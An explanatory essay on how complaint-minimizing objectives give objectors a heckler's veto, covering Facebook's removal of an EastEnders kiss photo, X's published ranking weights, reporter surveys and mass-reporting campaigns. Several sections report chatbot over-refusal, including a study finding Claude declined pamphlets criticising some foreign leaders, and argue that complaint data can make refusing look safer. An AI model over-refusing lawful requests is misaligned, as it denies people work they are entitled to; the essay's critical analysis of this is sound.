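# The heckler's veto in AI systems that minimize complaints

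## What is a heckler's veto, and how can an AI system's objective contain one?

A heckler's veto occurs when an authority silences a speaker because of how other people react, or how it expects them to react. The phrase comes from American free-speech law, where the authority is usually the police and the people reacting are usually a hostile crowd. Companies that run social networks and chatbots similarly have to decide whether to suppress a post or an answer that people object to, and they leave many of these decisions to software. If engineers build the software to keep complaints down, objectors can gain the power to suppress content by complaining, much as a hostile crowd can silence a speaker when the police are timid.

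In the spring of 2011 the John Snow, a pub in London, threw out two men on a first date after another customer complained that they were kissing. Richard Metzger, host of the online talk show *Dangerous Minds*, posted on Facebook about the protest that followed, using a publicity still of two male characters kissing in the BBC soap opera *EastEnders*. Facebook removed the post's photo, citing a ban on nudity and "any kind of graphic or sexually suggestive content" in an email to Metzger that the news site Today reprinted. After the press took up the story, Facebook said that the photo broke no rule and that the removal was an error, according to The Advocate (2011).

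Crawford and Gillespie (2014) open *What is a flag for?*, their essay on reporting tools, with this photograph. They write that several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and that an outcry over its removal forced Facebook to restore it and apologize. It is less certain than their account suggests that users flagged the photograph. Metzger, quoted in York's *On Facebook's Deletion of a Gay Kiss* (2011), only assumed that a complaint led to the removal, and he suspected one man, "Jerry". York thought that poorly trained reviewers or undisclosed automation could explain the removal. Zimmer, in *Facebook's Censorship Problem* (2011), wondered whether the company had changed its help page on how it reviews reports. Facebook never explained what had happened, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*.

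Metzger thought Facebook sided with complainers "as a matter of business expediency", not because it was homophobic. The BBC had also received complaints about the same storyline, but it answered that it treated the couple like any other on the show. An organisation can receive complaints without acting on them, and whether it acts depends largely on how much the complaints harm it.

### Kalven's phrase and its two meanings

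Harry Kalven, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave a set of lectures in Ohio in April 1964 and published them as *The Negro and the First Amendment* (1965). They covered the free-speech cases of the civil rights movement (Freedom Forum, *Heckler's Veto*). In one of these cases, police in Columbia, South Carolina, arrested 187 Black demonstrators who were marching and singing, because the officers feared what a hostile crowd would do (Schauer, 2019, *Costs and Challenges of the Hostile Audience*). Kalven wrote that if the police can silence the speaker, the law "in effect acknowledges a veto ...", who need only be hostile enough to use it (quoted in Cap City Free Press, 2017). The book's wording is "heckler veto", according to an American Dialect Society mailing-list thread, *heckler's veto*; the Supreme Court used the possessive when it cited Kalven in 1966.

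*Heckler's Veto*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes two ways people now use the phrase. In the legal sense, an authority silences the speaker, as when a crowd threatens violence and the police arrest the speaker. In the everyday sense, the heckler does it by shouting until no one can hear. Which sense applies determines who is at fault. If a man drowns out a speech with a megaphone, the fault is his, and the police could remove him. If they remove the speaker instead, the fault is theirs for using their power to do what the crowd wants. The legal sense applies to AI systems because a user can report a post, but only the company can delete it.

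The comparison is about structure and does not imply that anyone has broken the law. The First Amendment binds the government, not private bodies such as social networks and AI developers. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a private university does not violate the amendment by canceling a talk for fear of an attack, but it still treats the cancellation as a heckler's veto and a breach of academic freedom.

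A heckler's veto may keep the peace, but Patrick Schmidt argues in the First Amendment Encyclopedia that when threats work, opponents have a reason to threaten instead of arguing back. David Pozen, introducing an earlier version of Schauer's article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that the more trouble an audience causes, the more power it has, so the angriest audience gets the strongest veto. American courts have largely turned against the heckler's veto since the 1960s.

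### From the street to the feed to the chatbot

A heckler's veto on a street corner involves a speaker, hecklers, the police and people who came to listen. The listeners are easy to forget because they are quiet.

On a social network, the speaker is the user who posts, the heckler is the user who reports the post, and the authority is the company, acting through its reviewers and software. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the usual sequence. Software first compares an upload with databases of known forbidden material. If nothing matches, the post goes live, typically within seconds. It can then come up for review if a user reports it or if a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, flags it. A user can object with a click, without threatening a riot, and a company that gives way is more likely to be worried about staff time, advertisers or bad press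 than about public order.

With a chatbot, the roles are harder to assign. The *requester* is the person who asks for something. The *objector* is the person or group that complains, often someone other than the requester who may never have seen the answer. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, by Tang for the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. For the Thai pamphlet, the requester is the user who wants it, the likely objectors are the Thai authorities and the king's admirers, and Anthropic, which trained Claude, has the role the police had. Whether the speaker is the requester, the chatbot or the company is a difficult legal question, but for the mechanism it is enough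 that someone asked for a text that was lawful where they live and did not get it.

These pamphlets come from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The study describes the risk as free speech infringements "by proxy" and leaves open whether the developers intended the result. The refusals alone don't prove that complaints caused them, because a model could be just as cautious due to its training text or its developer's wish to obey local law. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who study free speech at Vanderbilt University, had reported in 2024 that chatbots often withheld output on issues their makers considered controversial, which is closer to what a fear of complaints would produce.

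A chatbot's silence also leaves less evidence than a deleted post. Facebook could restore Metzger's photograph because he had posted it and knew it was gone. A developer who trains a model to decline a topic prevents answers from being written, and the people who would have received them may never find out.

### Objectives, scores and refusals

A preference for fewer complaints gets into software through its *objective*, the quantity that engineers try to increase or decrease, either directly or through a training procedure. An objective can be a formula in the program or a business target that guides the people who adjust the program.

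In a social feed, the objective usually works through a *ranking score*. The software scores each post a user might see, using signals such as likes, shares and reports, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. On Reddit, for example, readers' upvotes and downvotes make some posts more visible than others. A post with a low score can stay on the site while almost nobody sees it.

Training shapes how a language model responds. A developer shows two answers to the same request to *raters*, people it pays to judge outputs or label content, and asks which is better. Some developers replace some of the raters with another AI model. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers raters would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make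 high-scoring answers more likely. After enough rounds, the raters' judgements affect conversations that they never read. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) links this directly to social media, arguing that methods that train a model with rewards and penalties often function as content moderation policies and can share their problems.

This is also how a model learns when to refuse. A *refusal* is a response that declines the task openly or evades it, for instance by giving a bland paragraph on respectful debate when the requester wanted an argument for one side. Many refusals are right, but an *over-refusal* declines something that the system's own rules allow. A *refusal disparity* is a difference in refusal rates between requests that differ only in topic, viewpoint, target or group, such as requests for pamphlets about two kings.

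A *complaint-minimizing objective* is any training goal, ranking formula or business target that scores a system worse when complaints rise, even if the system has other goals too. Examples include a ranking formula that subtracts points for reports and a manager's target of fewer angry emails per month.

### Who complains

"Complaint" covers any recorded objection, and the people behind the different kinds have little in common.

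| Kind of complaint | Who sends it |
|---|---|
| Report or flag | A user who comes across a post or an answer; sometimes an organisation with special reporting tools |
| Block, mute or hide | A user who wants to stop seeing an account or a post |
| Downvote or low rating | A reader of a feed, or the requester who received a chatbot's answer |
| "Unsafe" label | A rater, working from the developer's instructions |
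| Legal notice | A copyright owner, a person who alleges defamation, a government body |
| Public protest | Campaigners, journalists, politicians, customers |

A user may mute something only because it is boring. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts, describes muting, blocking and hiding as safety options that a platform can offer alongside the report, so one annoyed user can generate several signals. A rater may mark a text unsafe because the instructions require it, even without personally objecting to it. Some objectors also carry more weight than others. In 2014 YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers" who could flag up to 20 videos at a time, and a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police had that status.

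A company loses much of this detail when it turns objections into data. In Crawford and Gillespie's extreme case, the video service Vine, users could report a post but could not give a reason or withdraw the report. They also found people flagging posts as a prank, to hurt a competitor, or to punish someone for a quarrel elsewhere, and a count of flags includes these along with reports from people who were sincerely offended.

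Still, a company that ignored complaints would fail the people who most need to make them. In 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned for a woman's portrait on British banknotes, received many rape threats on Twitter and found its complaint system inadequate. More than 120,000 people signed a petition, and Twitter added a button for reporting individual tweets. Within weeks white supremacists were using that button to shut down feminists' accounts. Coordinating reports to get a post or account removed is called *mass reporting*.

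### Contested content

How a platform should respond to complaints depends on the kind of material. It should clearly act on reports of rape threats. The hard case is *contested content*, which is lawful and within the system's stated rules but which a substantial group objects to.

That definition excludes the removal of illegal material, which platforms often handle through "notice and takedown", removing an item after someone sends a legal notice. It also excludes the removal of lawful material that breaks a platform's published rules. *Facts and Where to Find Them*, a review of research on moderation, stresses how wide this second category is, since private rules often forbid a good deal of speech that the law permits. For example, a property-listing site that removes political essays is not enforcing a heckler's veto if it has stated that the site is for property listings.

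Facebook conceded that the *EastEnders* photograph broke no rule, so by its own account the photograph was contested content. Other cases are borderline. A health service in Leicester made a film about teenage pregnancy with a simulated birth in a schoolyard. YouTube removed it after users flagged it as too graphic, then restored it on learning where it came from. Words such as "graphic" and "suggestive" leave room for interpretation, and complaints can push a platform toward removal. The platform may then sincerely report that it removes only what breaks its rules. Whether content is allowed also depends on the country, since a pamphlet against a king can be lawful in one and a crime in another.

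### The claim

If a system counts objections to a piece of material but not its value to anyone else, the people who object can decide what everyone gets.

Crawford and Gillespie found this imbalance in the design of the buttons. A user can report a video, but can't flag it as troubling and still worth keeping. Viewers who do not flag a video may approve of it, not care, or dislike it but think it should stay up, and it is almost impossible to tell which. Only the flaggers, generally a tiny fraction of the audience, leave a record of their opinion about removal.

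A flag alone is not a veto, though. In 2009 YouTube's staff kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests, because they judged it newsworthy even though it broke the rules on violence. The claim concerns systems in which nobody weighs the value of the material against the objections in this way, perhaps because there is too much material for people to review, or because the objective has no term for value.

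Crawford and Gillespie also give a reason to doubt that complaints cause removals, even where the two are correlated. Because flags are vague, a company can cite them when it wants to take something down and explain them away when it does not. If so, the company is deciding for its own reasons and using the heckler's complaint as an excuse. To find out whether complaints cause removals, one would have to change the complaints, or the weight the system gives them, and see whether the outcome changes.

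No known study traces the whole chain from a penalty on complaints to a system that withholds lawful material from some people more than others, so the case has to draw on separate bodies of work. Researchers on moderation have studied who reports posts and what platforms do next, while auditors have put politically sensitive requests to language models and compared the answers. Free-expression law adds more than eighty years of argument about when an audience's anger can justify stopping a speaker. The link between a person's complaint and a model's refusal has the weakest support, because the records that could be used to test it are internal to the companies.

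## How does a penalty on complaints push contested content down?

The effect follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a feed's software scores each item by adding what its audience gains and subtracting what its complaints cost:

score = (share who value it × benefit) − (share who complain × penalty)

Suppose the benefit is 1 and the penalty is 20. An essay that 40% of viewers value and 2% complain about scores 0.4 − (20 × 0.02) = 0. A photograph of a sunset that 10% value and nobody complains about scores 0.1. The software ranks the photograph higher, although four times as many people value the essay. The essay would rank higher only if fewer than 1.5% of viewers complained about it.

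With these numbers, an item scores above zero only if more than 20 people value it for every person who complains. Contested content tends to fail that test because, by definition, a substantial group objects to it, while an item that nobody minds passes even if hardly anyone wants it. The formula doesn't consider the essay's subject, and nobody at the company has to dislike the essay for it to score low.

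A large penalty on complaints is sometimes justified. If the item were a threat of rape instead of an essay, a complaint might well represent a harm twenty times as large as an ordinary reader's enjoyment, and a penalty of 20 would be about right. The same penalty is harder to defend if it reflects the company's own costs, such as reviewers' wages or an advertiser's annoyance, because the score then falls by more than the harm to anyone in the audience.

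The software can also undercount the benefit, because satisfied viewers often leave no record. If only a quarter of the people who value the essay click anything, the software records 10% instead of 40%, and the score drops from 0 to −0.3. In the extreme case, the formula has no benefit term, so every item that draws no complaints gets the top score, and a blank page scores as well as the sunset.

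### One viewer, everybody, or the first complaint

The power that the penalty gives objectors depends on how many people each decision covers. Suppose an essay has 1,000 potential viewers, of whom 400 would value it, 30 would complain and 570 would not care. If the software makes a single decision for everybody, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and it withholds the essay from all 1,000. The 30 objectors outweigh the 400 people who would value the essay, and 21 objectors would have been enough to block it.

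If the software instead makes a separate decision for each viewer and predicts every reaction perfectly, it shows the essay to the 400 and hides it from the 30. The objectors avoid something they dislike without affecting anyone else. Real systems that rank for each viewer predict imperfectly, so their results fall somewhere between these two.

The strictest rule removes an item at the first complaint. If each viewer has a probability *p* of complaining, independently of the others, then each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* viewers stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one complaint is

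1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If only one viewer in a thousand would complain about an item, the chance of at least one complaint is about 10% with 100 viewers, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. That chance is the same whether the other viewers loved the item or ignored it. A penalty on complaints is therefore hardest on popular material, since a larger audience is more likely to include someone who objects.

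Raising the threshold only delays the problem. If the software waits for ten complaints, an item with the same complaint rate has a 54% chance of reaching ten when 10,000 people see it, and is almost certain to when 20,000 do. A company can avoid this by dividing complaints by views, which turns the count back into a share, as in the first formula.

In practice, viewers are not independent, because objectors cluster. An item may circulate for weeks without a complaint and then reach a community that hates it. One determined person who goes looking for things to report can also make the first complaint come sooner. Metzger suspected a single man of getting the *EastEnders* photograph taken down, and under a first-complaint rule his complaint would have been enough.

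### X's published weights

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its ranking code to compare this toy formula with a real one. In January 2026 it released code for its "For You" feed but withheld the weights (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). On 13 August it added the weights it was using, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

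When someone opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each one, a model called Phoenix predicts about sixty things the viewer might do, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the August code. Most of the predictions are probabilities, such as how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, mute its author or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then makes some adjustments, selects 50 posts and shows 35.

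The table compares the August weights for some of these actions with those Twitter published in 2023. The 2023 figures come from PostEverywhere, a software vendor, and from a website called *Engagement Weight Calculator*.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −74, a single weight for all negative feedback short of a report | −43.2 |
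| Mute the author | included above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | included above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

To see how the weights interact, take a viewer with invented probabilities: a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of reporting it. Leaving out every other action, the August score is

(0.05 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 5) − (0.001 × 234) = 0.025 + 0.05 − 0.234 = −0.159

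The post scores below zero even though the viewer is fifty times as likely to like it as to report it. The score would be zero at a report probability of 0.075 ÷ 234, or about 0.03%.

The 2023 weights give −0.209 for the same viewer, with a break-even point of about 0.04%. A penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. X cut the report penalty by more than a third between the two releases, but it cut the weight on replies even more, so for this mix of reactions a slightly lower risk of a report is now enough to make the score negative.

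X also changes the weights often. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps, while the weights for reports, mutes and blocks had stayed the same. Relative to a like, the "not interested" penalty has shrunk since August from about 86 times the weight to about 79 times, even though the penalty itself has grown. The ratio for a report has fallen from 468 to about 330.

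The software rescales all negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so posts with negative totals rank below every other post but keep their order among themselves. Mintlify's *Scoring and Ranking*, a documentation page on the earlier 2026 code, quotes a function that does this. With thousands of candidates for 50 places, a post in that band has little chance of appearing.

The score alone doesn't show how many readers a post loses. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained why in his analysis of the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A score affects reach only through a long feedback loop between users and the software, so doubling a post's score could more than double its audience or increase it by much less. Only the company can measure the effect, by running experiments on its users.

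### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Many people concluded in August that one report cancels out 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. People had read the weights in a similar way in 2023, when *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an article from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, described a reply as worth 27 retweets if the published figures were taken at face value.

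The 468 claim is wrong because the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past actions. Each time a post is a candidate for someone's feed, the software estimates how likely that person is to like it and how likely they are to report it. A report on a post with 468 likes therefore does not subtract 234 from anything.

Antipov reports that X's engineers explained this in a comment added to the code on 14 August. They wrote that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. If a report is exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term subtracts 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds. On an ordinary post, predicted reports therefore cancel less than half of what predicted likes add, and other actions, such as replies, raise the score further.

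The hypothetical viewer above was fifty times as likely to like a post as to report it, so that viewer was at least twenty times more inclined to report than average. The penalty barely affects most posts for most viewers, but it strongly affects posts that the model predicts a particular viewer will find objectionable, and those are often the contested ones. Before X released the weights, PPC Land had already concluded that borderline posts likely to attract blocks or reports would lose rank even if they broke no rules.

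But a post that makes people argue can also keep a positive score despite a good deal of predicted reporting, because people reply to things that annoy them. Another invented viewer might have a 3% chance of liking a post, a 6% chance of replying and a 2% chance of quoting it. Quoting also carries a weight of 5. The positive terms add up to 0.415, so the score stays above zero until the report probability reaches about 0.18%, more than five times the earlier limit.

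There is evidence that X's feed favours posts that provoke arguments. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that the feed put engagement above everything else and served more ragebait to people who said they were Democrats. X's formula penalizes controversial posts much more heavily if people would report them without replying than if they would stay to argue. A frank post about sex or religion may therefore be more likely to be pushed down than a political insult, although nobody seems to have measured this.

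### What personalization limits and what it leaves open

Because X scores each post separately for each viewer, people who hate a post mostly reduce its chances of being shown to people like themselves. Social Media Today wrote that the penalties "will only apply to that viewer", but X's comment, as Antipov relays it, says only that a reaction mainly affects what the software recommends to people who behave similarly. The comment also says that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. If members of a chat group organise to follow a link to a post and report it, their reports should therefore not have the same effect on its rank.

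People who never complain can still be shown less contested content because they resemble people who do. For example, a member of a conservative church may like to read criticism of it. If most members with similar habits report such criticism, the model may predict that this one will too. The member would then see less of it without having complained.

The model also has to predict very rare events. In the first example, a post sank when the chance of a report passed 0.03%. At that rate, 10,000 views produce about three reports, far too few to judge a new post on its own record. The model must therefore rely on how similar viewers reacted to similar posts. This could lower the rank of a careful essay on abortion because other posts about abortion drew reports. The published code doesn't show whether this happens on X. The August release includes synthetic data for experiments, but that data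 can't show which real posts have a high predicted chance of a report.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that coordinated reports could still influence the model's training or X's moderation and safety systems outside the formula, so the code does not rule out an effect from organised reporting.

One of these separate systems is much closer to a single decision for everybody. After ranking, X checks each post for safety labels, such as spam, graphic images or abuse, and then shows the post, puts it behind a warning or drops it. The rules are stricter for viewers who don't follow the author. Some of the labels come from classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much bad material as possible, which also produces more false alarms. A mislabeled post can therefore stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from everyone else's recommendations at once. The accounts of the code don't show how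 much user reports contribute to these labels. If they contribute a lot, personal ranking gives an author little protection against them.

A chatbot is in a similar position when its developer trains one model and serves it to everyone. If the model learns in training to decline a topic, it refuses people who would have welcomed an answer as well as those who would have complained about one.

### Nobody complains about what they never saw

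A penalty on complaints can also keep a system from correcting a bad estimate. Suppose the essay's true complaint rate is 1%, so its correct score is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, well above the sunset's. The software does not know the rate, so it shows the essay to 100 people and counts the complaints. The average would be one, but by chance about 8% of such essays will draw three or more, which puts the estimated rate at 3% or higher and the score at −0.2 or lower. The software then stops showing those essays, so it collects no new evidence and the bad estimate stays.

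An error in the other direction corrects itself. If an item with a true complaint rate of 3% gets no complaints from its first 100 viewers, the software keeps showing it. Complaints then arrive, the estimated rate rises and the software shows the item less. Over time, the system corrects its mistakes when it shows items too much, but not when it withholds them too much. This happens even if the penalty is exactly right and every complaint is sincere.

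The system learns how people react to an item only if it shows the item, a problem called *one-sided feedback*. Engineers can reduce it by occasionally showing items that have a low score or a short record, and accepting some complaints to get this feedback.

X does this for one kind of post. In the August code, the software could lift one post at a time to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By December X had raised the follower limit to 50,000, according to Mick. The rule gives new posts from smaller accounts a chance to attract readers. It is not designed to retest subjects that the model has learned to avoid, and it does not apply to posts from large accounts.

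One-sided feedback is a smaller problem in a ranked feed than in my example of a hidden essay, because X's model can learn about a hidden post from similar posts it did show. The problem is worst when a whole category disappears, because the model then has no similar posts to learn from.

A chatbot user knows when the model refuses and can give the refusal a low rating. The developer learns from the rating that the user was annoyed, but nobody can rate the answer that the model did not write. If the developer records complaints about answers more carefully than complaints about refusals, the data will make refusing look safer than it is.

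### Human officials under the same pressure

Public officials face a similar imbalance, which the economist Canice Prendergast modelled in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003). In a simple version of the model, an official decides whether to grant a benefit, such as disability payments, that every applicant wants but only some should receive. Superiors cannot check every case, so they use complaints to decide which ones to review. Applicants complain if the official wrongly turns them down, but not if the official wrongly approves them.

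Suppose the official thinks there is a 70% chance that an applicant does not qualify. Refusal is the better decision, but there is a 30% chance that it is a mistake, which the applicant will expose. An official who cares mainly about staying out of trouble will approve, because no complaint will reveal a wrongful approval. Prendergast showed that an agency may then have good reason to ignore some legitimate complaints, because taking all of them seriously would push its staff into giving in too often.

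The person most likely to complain about a police officer is often the suspect, who wants to be left alone. An officer who makes a lawful arrest may face a complaint, but one who drives past a crime usually will not, because the victim seldom knows that a patrol car went by. Complaints therefore push officers toward doing less.

Prendergast tested this idea on the Los Angeles Police Department in *"Drive and Wave"* (2021). The title is the officers' own phrase for driving past trouble and waving. In 1998 the department began to investigate complaints from the public much more strictly, and arrests per reported crime fell by about 40%. They recovered after the department relaxed the rules under a new chief in late 2002.

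The recovery makes the study more persuasive than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a slow trend in crime or policing would not reverse at the same moment as the rules. But the study was not a randomised experiment. The Rampart scandal, in which officers of an anti-gang unit were found to have framed and beaten suspects, broke during the strict period, damaging morale and leading to other reforms. The change of chief in 2002 also affected more than the handling of complaints. Nor did the public necessarily lose from the fall in arrests, since some of the missing arrests may have been bad ones, which the stricter rules were meant to prevent.

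As an analogy for software, the study supports the direction of the effect but is little guide to its size. Police officers have careers, friends and grudges, and some may have slowed down in protest. A ranking formula has no such motives, but it applies its penalty to every item, whereas a conscientious officer would sometimes make an arrest despite expecting a complaint.

The same kind of oversight led to too much approval in the benefits office and too little action in the patrol car because different people could complain. A penalty on complaints should likewise make a chatbot too willing to comply if most of its developer's complaints come from requesters angry about refusals, and make it refuse too much if most come from third parties angry about answers.

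## Who files complaints, and can groups organise them to silence others?

Penalizing a system for complaints pushes it toward whatever the people who complain want, and most people don't complain. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, surveyed about 3,000 American Twitter users and found that 32% had ever reported content for breaking the rules. Quint et al. (2026) cite similar figures for Germany, where 34% of the public had reported something to a platform and about 5% had gone through an outside organisation.

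Some kinds of people report much more readily than others, and some of them do it in groups. A platform therefore can't treat reports as a rough opinion poll, as it could if the people who report were a random third of users.

### What a report can express

A platform decides in advance which objections its users can make. When Crawford and Gillespie compared reporting tools in 2014, Tumblr users could report another user under "Spam", "Harassment" or "No Thanks". YouTube offered menus and submenus, and a box for up to 500 characters of explanation. The Guardian required people to type a reason when they reported a reader's comment. The photo site Flickr let most pictures stay as long as their owners rated them correctly as safe, moderate or restricted, so users could flag a picture only for having the wrong rating. They had no way to tell the company that a picture should not be on Flickr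 at all.

The categories in a reporting menu affect what people claim. YouTube reviewed some categories sooner than others, so a user who wanted a video removed had a reason to pick the most alarming category that was at all plausible.

Even sincere users rarely base their reports on the rules. The 25 people interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets*, most of them from marginalised groups, had all flagged something in the previous month. They generally decided by conscience that a post was wrong, then looked for a reporting category that fitted. Only two had consulted a platform's guidelines. "According to me, going to my judgment, this post is bad," one man said. Such a report is good evidence that somebody thinks a post is wrong, but much weaker evidence that it breaks a rule. Contested content can therefore attract many reports without anyone acting in bad faith.

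More than half of the interviewees thought every user has a duty to flag, and one compared it to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Some flagged posts because friends asked them to. Most of them looked at the post first, but one said he might flag it "without even checking it". The same man sometimes liked offensive posts, hoping they would spread and attract more flags, so it would have been wrong to treat his likes as approval. The interviewees flagged and liked posts for many different reasons, though 25 interviews are too few to tell how common each one is.

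### Who reports more than others

In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues tested whether people report a post more often because of who wrote it. In July 2021 they showed 2,500 members of an American survey panel four short imitation Twitter feeds. Each had one inflammatory post and two decoys, and participants ticked any post they would report for violating community standards. One inflammatory post called all police officers racist. Another said we would be better off if "entitled Antifa pricks" were all dead. The researchers wrote the inflammatory posts to provoke people without breaking the usual rules against credible threats and hate speech, so by their standard every report of these posts was a mistake.

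Researchers randomly varied the name and photograph attached to each inflammatory post, so that the author appeared to be a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, or was anonymous. They expected women and Black authors to be reported more often, but the average reporting rate was around 40% whoever the author was, and none of the four identities differed significantly from the anonymous version. Participants were also no less likely to report authors of their own race or gender.

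The participants' characteristics made more difference. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report all four posts, including the one attacking the police, so the difference was not just each party reporting the other. Women reported two of the posts more often than men did, and older people also reported two of them more often. Feezell and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so the results need confirming. If they hold up, a system that counts reports gives extra weight to groups that report more readily.

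The 40% rate is a poor guide to reporting on real platforms, because people who tick a box in a survey to say they would report something may not stop scrolling to do it. On X, reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes, according to its engineers.

Quint et al. studied people known to have filed real reports with REspect!, a German organisation that takes reports of possibly illegal posts from the public. European law requires platforms to give the organisation's notices priority. Between May 2024 and July 2025, REspect! sent a survey link to everyone who filed a report, and the researchers compared 699 of the replies with a sample of 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German population. The study was not an experiment, so it describes the people who filed reports but can't show what made them do so.

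The reporters stood well to the left of the general public and put more weight on protecting people from harmful speech than on free expression. They were also unusually active in politics. In the previous year, 84% had signed a petition and half had been to a protest. When asked why they report content in general, 35% chose civic duty and 19% chose advocacy for a cause. Only 18% had reported an attack on themselves, while 39% had reported an attack on a group they didn't belong to.

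These people selected themselves twice. They took the trouble to use an outside organisation, and then they filled in an unpaid survey that only 5–11% of those invited completed. People who report a Facebook post with two taps may be much more ordinary. The two samples also answered differently worded questions about ideology, although the gap between them is probably too big for wording to explain. Quint et al. also had to discard 156 inauthentic responses because opponents of REspect! attacked the reporting portal and its survey during the study.

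### Judging an opponent's comment

People who object to a view can sincerely believe that the problem is how someone expressed it. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues studied this in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*. In 2017 they asked several hundred Americans for their views on abortion. Two weeks later they invited the same people to do an apparently unrelated task, flagging inappropriate comments on a new blog. The 223 people in the final sample read 40 comments, of which 15 favoured abortion rights, 15 opposed them and 10 were about something else. The researchers told them that the blog's administrator would delete every comment they flagged.

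On average, the participants removed 25.6% of the comments that opposed their own side and 20.4% of those that supported it. Most of this gap came from people whose identity was closely tied to the cause, which psychologists call *identity fusion* and measure with statements such as "I am one with the pro-choice position". Strongly fused participants removed 29.6% of opposing comments and 15.8% of supporting ones, compared with 20.7% and 20.4% for weakly fused participants. The strongly fused group also singled out opposing comments that a panel of judges had rated inoffensive.

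Participants who opposed abortion showed the larger bias, perhaps partly because the other side's comments seem to have been ruder. To correct for this, Ashokkumar and colleagues balanced the comments for offensiveness before a second study of 540 people. They also ran a third study on gun rights. In both, people again removed the other side's comments more often, even courteous ones.

These participants could have shown this bias without lying, because they were told to remove inappropriate content and a person committed to one side may honestly find an opposing argument inappropriate. Asking users to report only in good faith would therefore not remove the bias. It also affects people with direct power over what others read, such as the nearly 100,000 volunteer moderators on Reddit.

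### A few reporters and a few targets

A small number of people can file a large number of complaints. Most of the people Quint et al. surveyed had used REspect! only once, but a small group of frequent reporters made a disproportionate share of the submissions. These frequent reporters were also more alike politically than the rest. Counting reports therefore gives their opinions more weight than counting people would.

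Reports are also concentrated on a small share of accounts. Twitter said in 2018 that 1% of accounts drew the majority of reports, and Jiménez-Durán calculates that users reported about 11% of active accounts in the second half of 2020. The accounts in that 1% might be the worst offenders, the most widely read or the victims of reporting campaigns. A platform would need to respond differently in each case, but it can't tell which case it faces from the number of reports alone.

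### Why complaints that work attract more complaints

Someone who wants a post removed has a reason to report it whenever

(increase in the chance of removal) × (value of removal to that person) > effort of reporting

Whether a post breaks a rule affects the decision to report it only indirectly, through the chance of removal. If a platform starts to act on more reports, people who used to think reporting was a waste of time begin to do it. The number of complaints then rises even though nobody is posting anything worse.

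The essay in the earlier example scored zero when 40% of viewers valued it and 2% complained. With 1,000 viewers, that is 20 complaints. If ten members of a group chat decide to complain too, the rate rises to about 3% and the score falls to about −0.2, even though they haven't persuaded anyone that the essay is bad.

Each report also takes less effort in a group, because one person can find the target and choose the category for everyone. A script can reduce the effort to almost nothing. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, describes attackers who automate their reports against online creators.

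Crawford and Gillespie recount an early campaign of this kind. In 2007, bloggers angry about pro-Muslim videos on YouTube launched "Operation Smackdown". They published step-by-step instructions for flagging videos as promoting terrorism, collected their targets in playlists and announced a video of the day on Twitter. They attacked YouTube when it left a video up and celebrated when it removed one. Supporters could see from the celebrations that their flags were working, which gave them a reason to continue. The campaign was still active in 2011.

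One flagging campaign can provoke another. In 2012 a blogger accused Truth4Time, a conservative Facebook group, of organising its members to flag pro-gay groups. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because pro-gay activists were flagging its members' posts. Either way, some organised flagging seems to have taken place. If each side believes the other is doing it, both have a reason to report more.

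Coordination doesn't prove that complaints are false. *Cleaning Up the Streets* cites one study of Chinese celebrities' fans, who publicly organised to report posts criticising their idols, and another of Taylor Swift's fans, who reported nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of her. The two groups used similar methods, but a platform should have acted on the Swift fans' reports.

Interviewees in *Cleaning Up the Streets* became less willing to flag posts after platforms ignored their reports. One woman did not report a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. People who keep reporting after being ignored are likely to be the most determined, so the remaining reports may be even less representative. The users of REspect! fit this description, since they went there mainly because the large platforms did not act.

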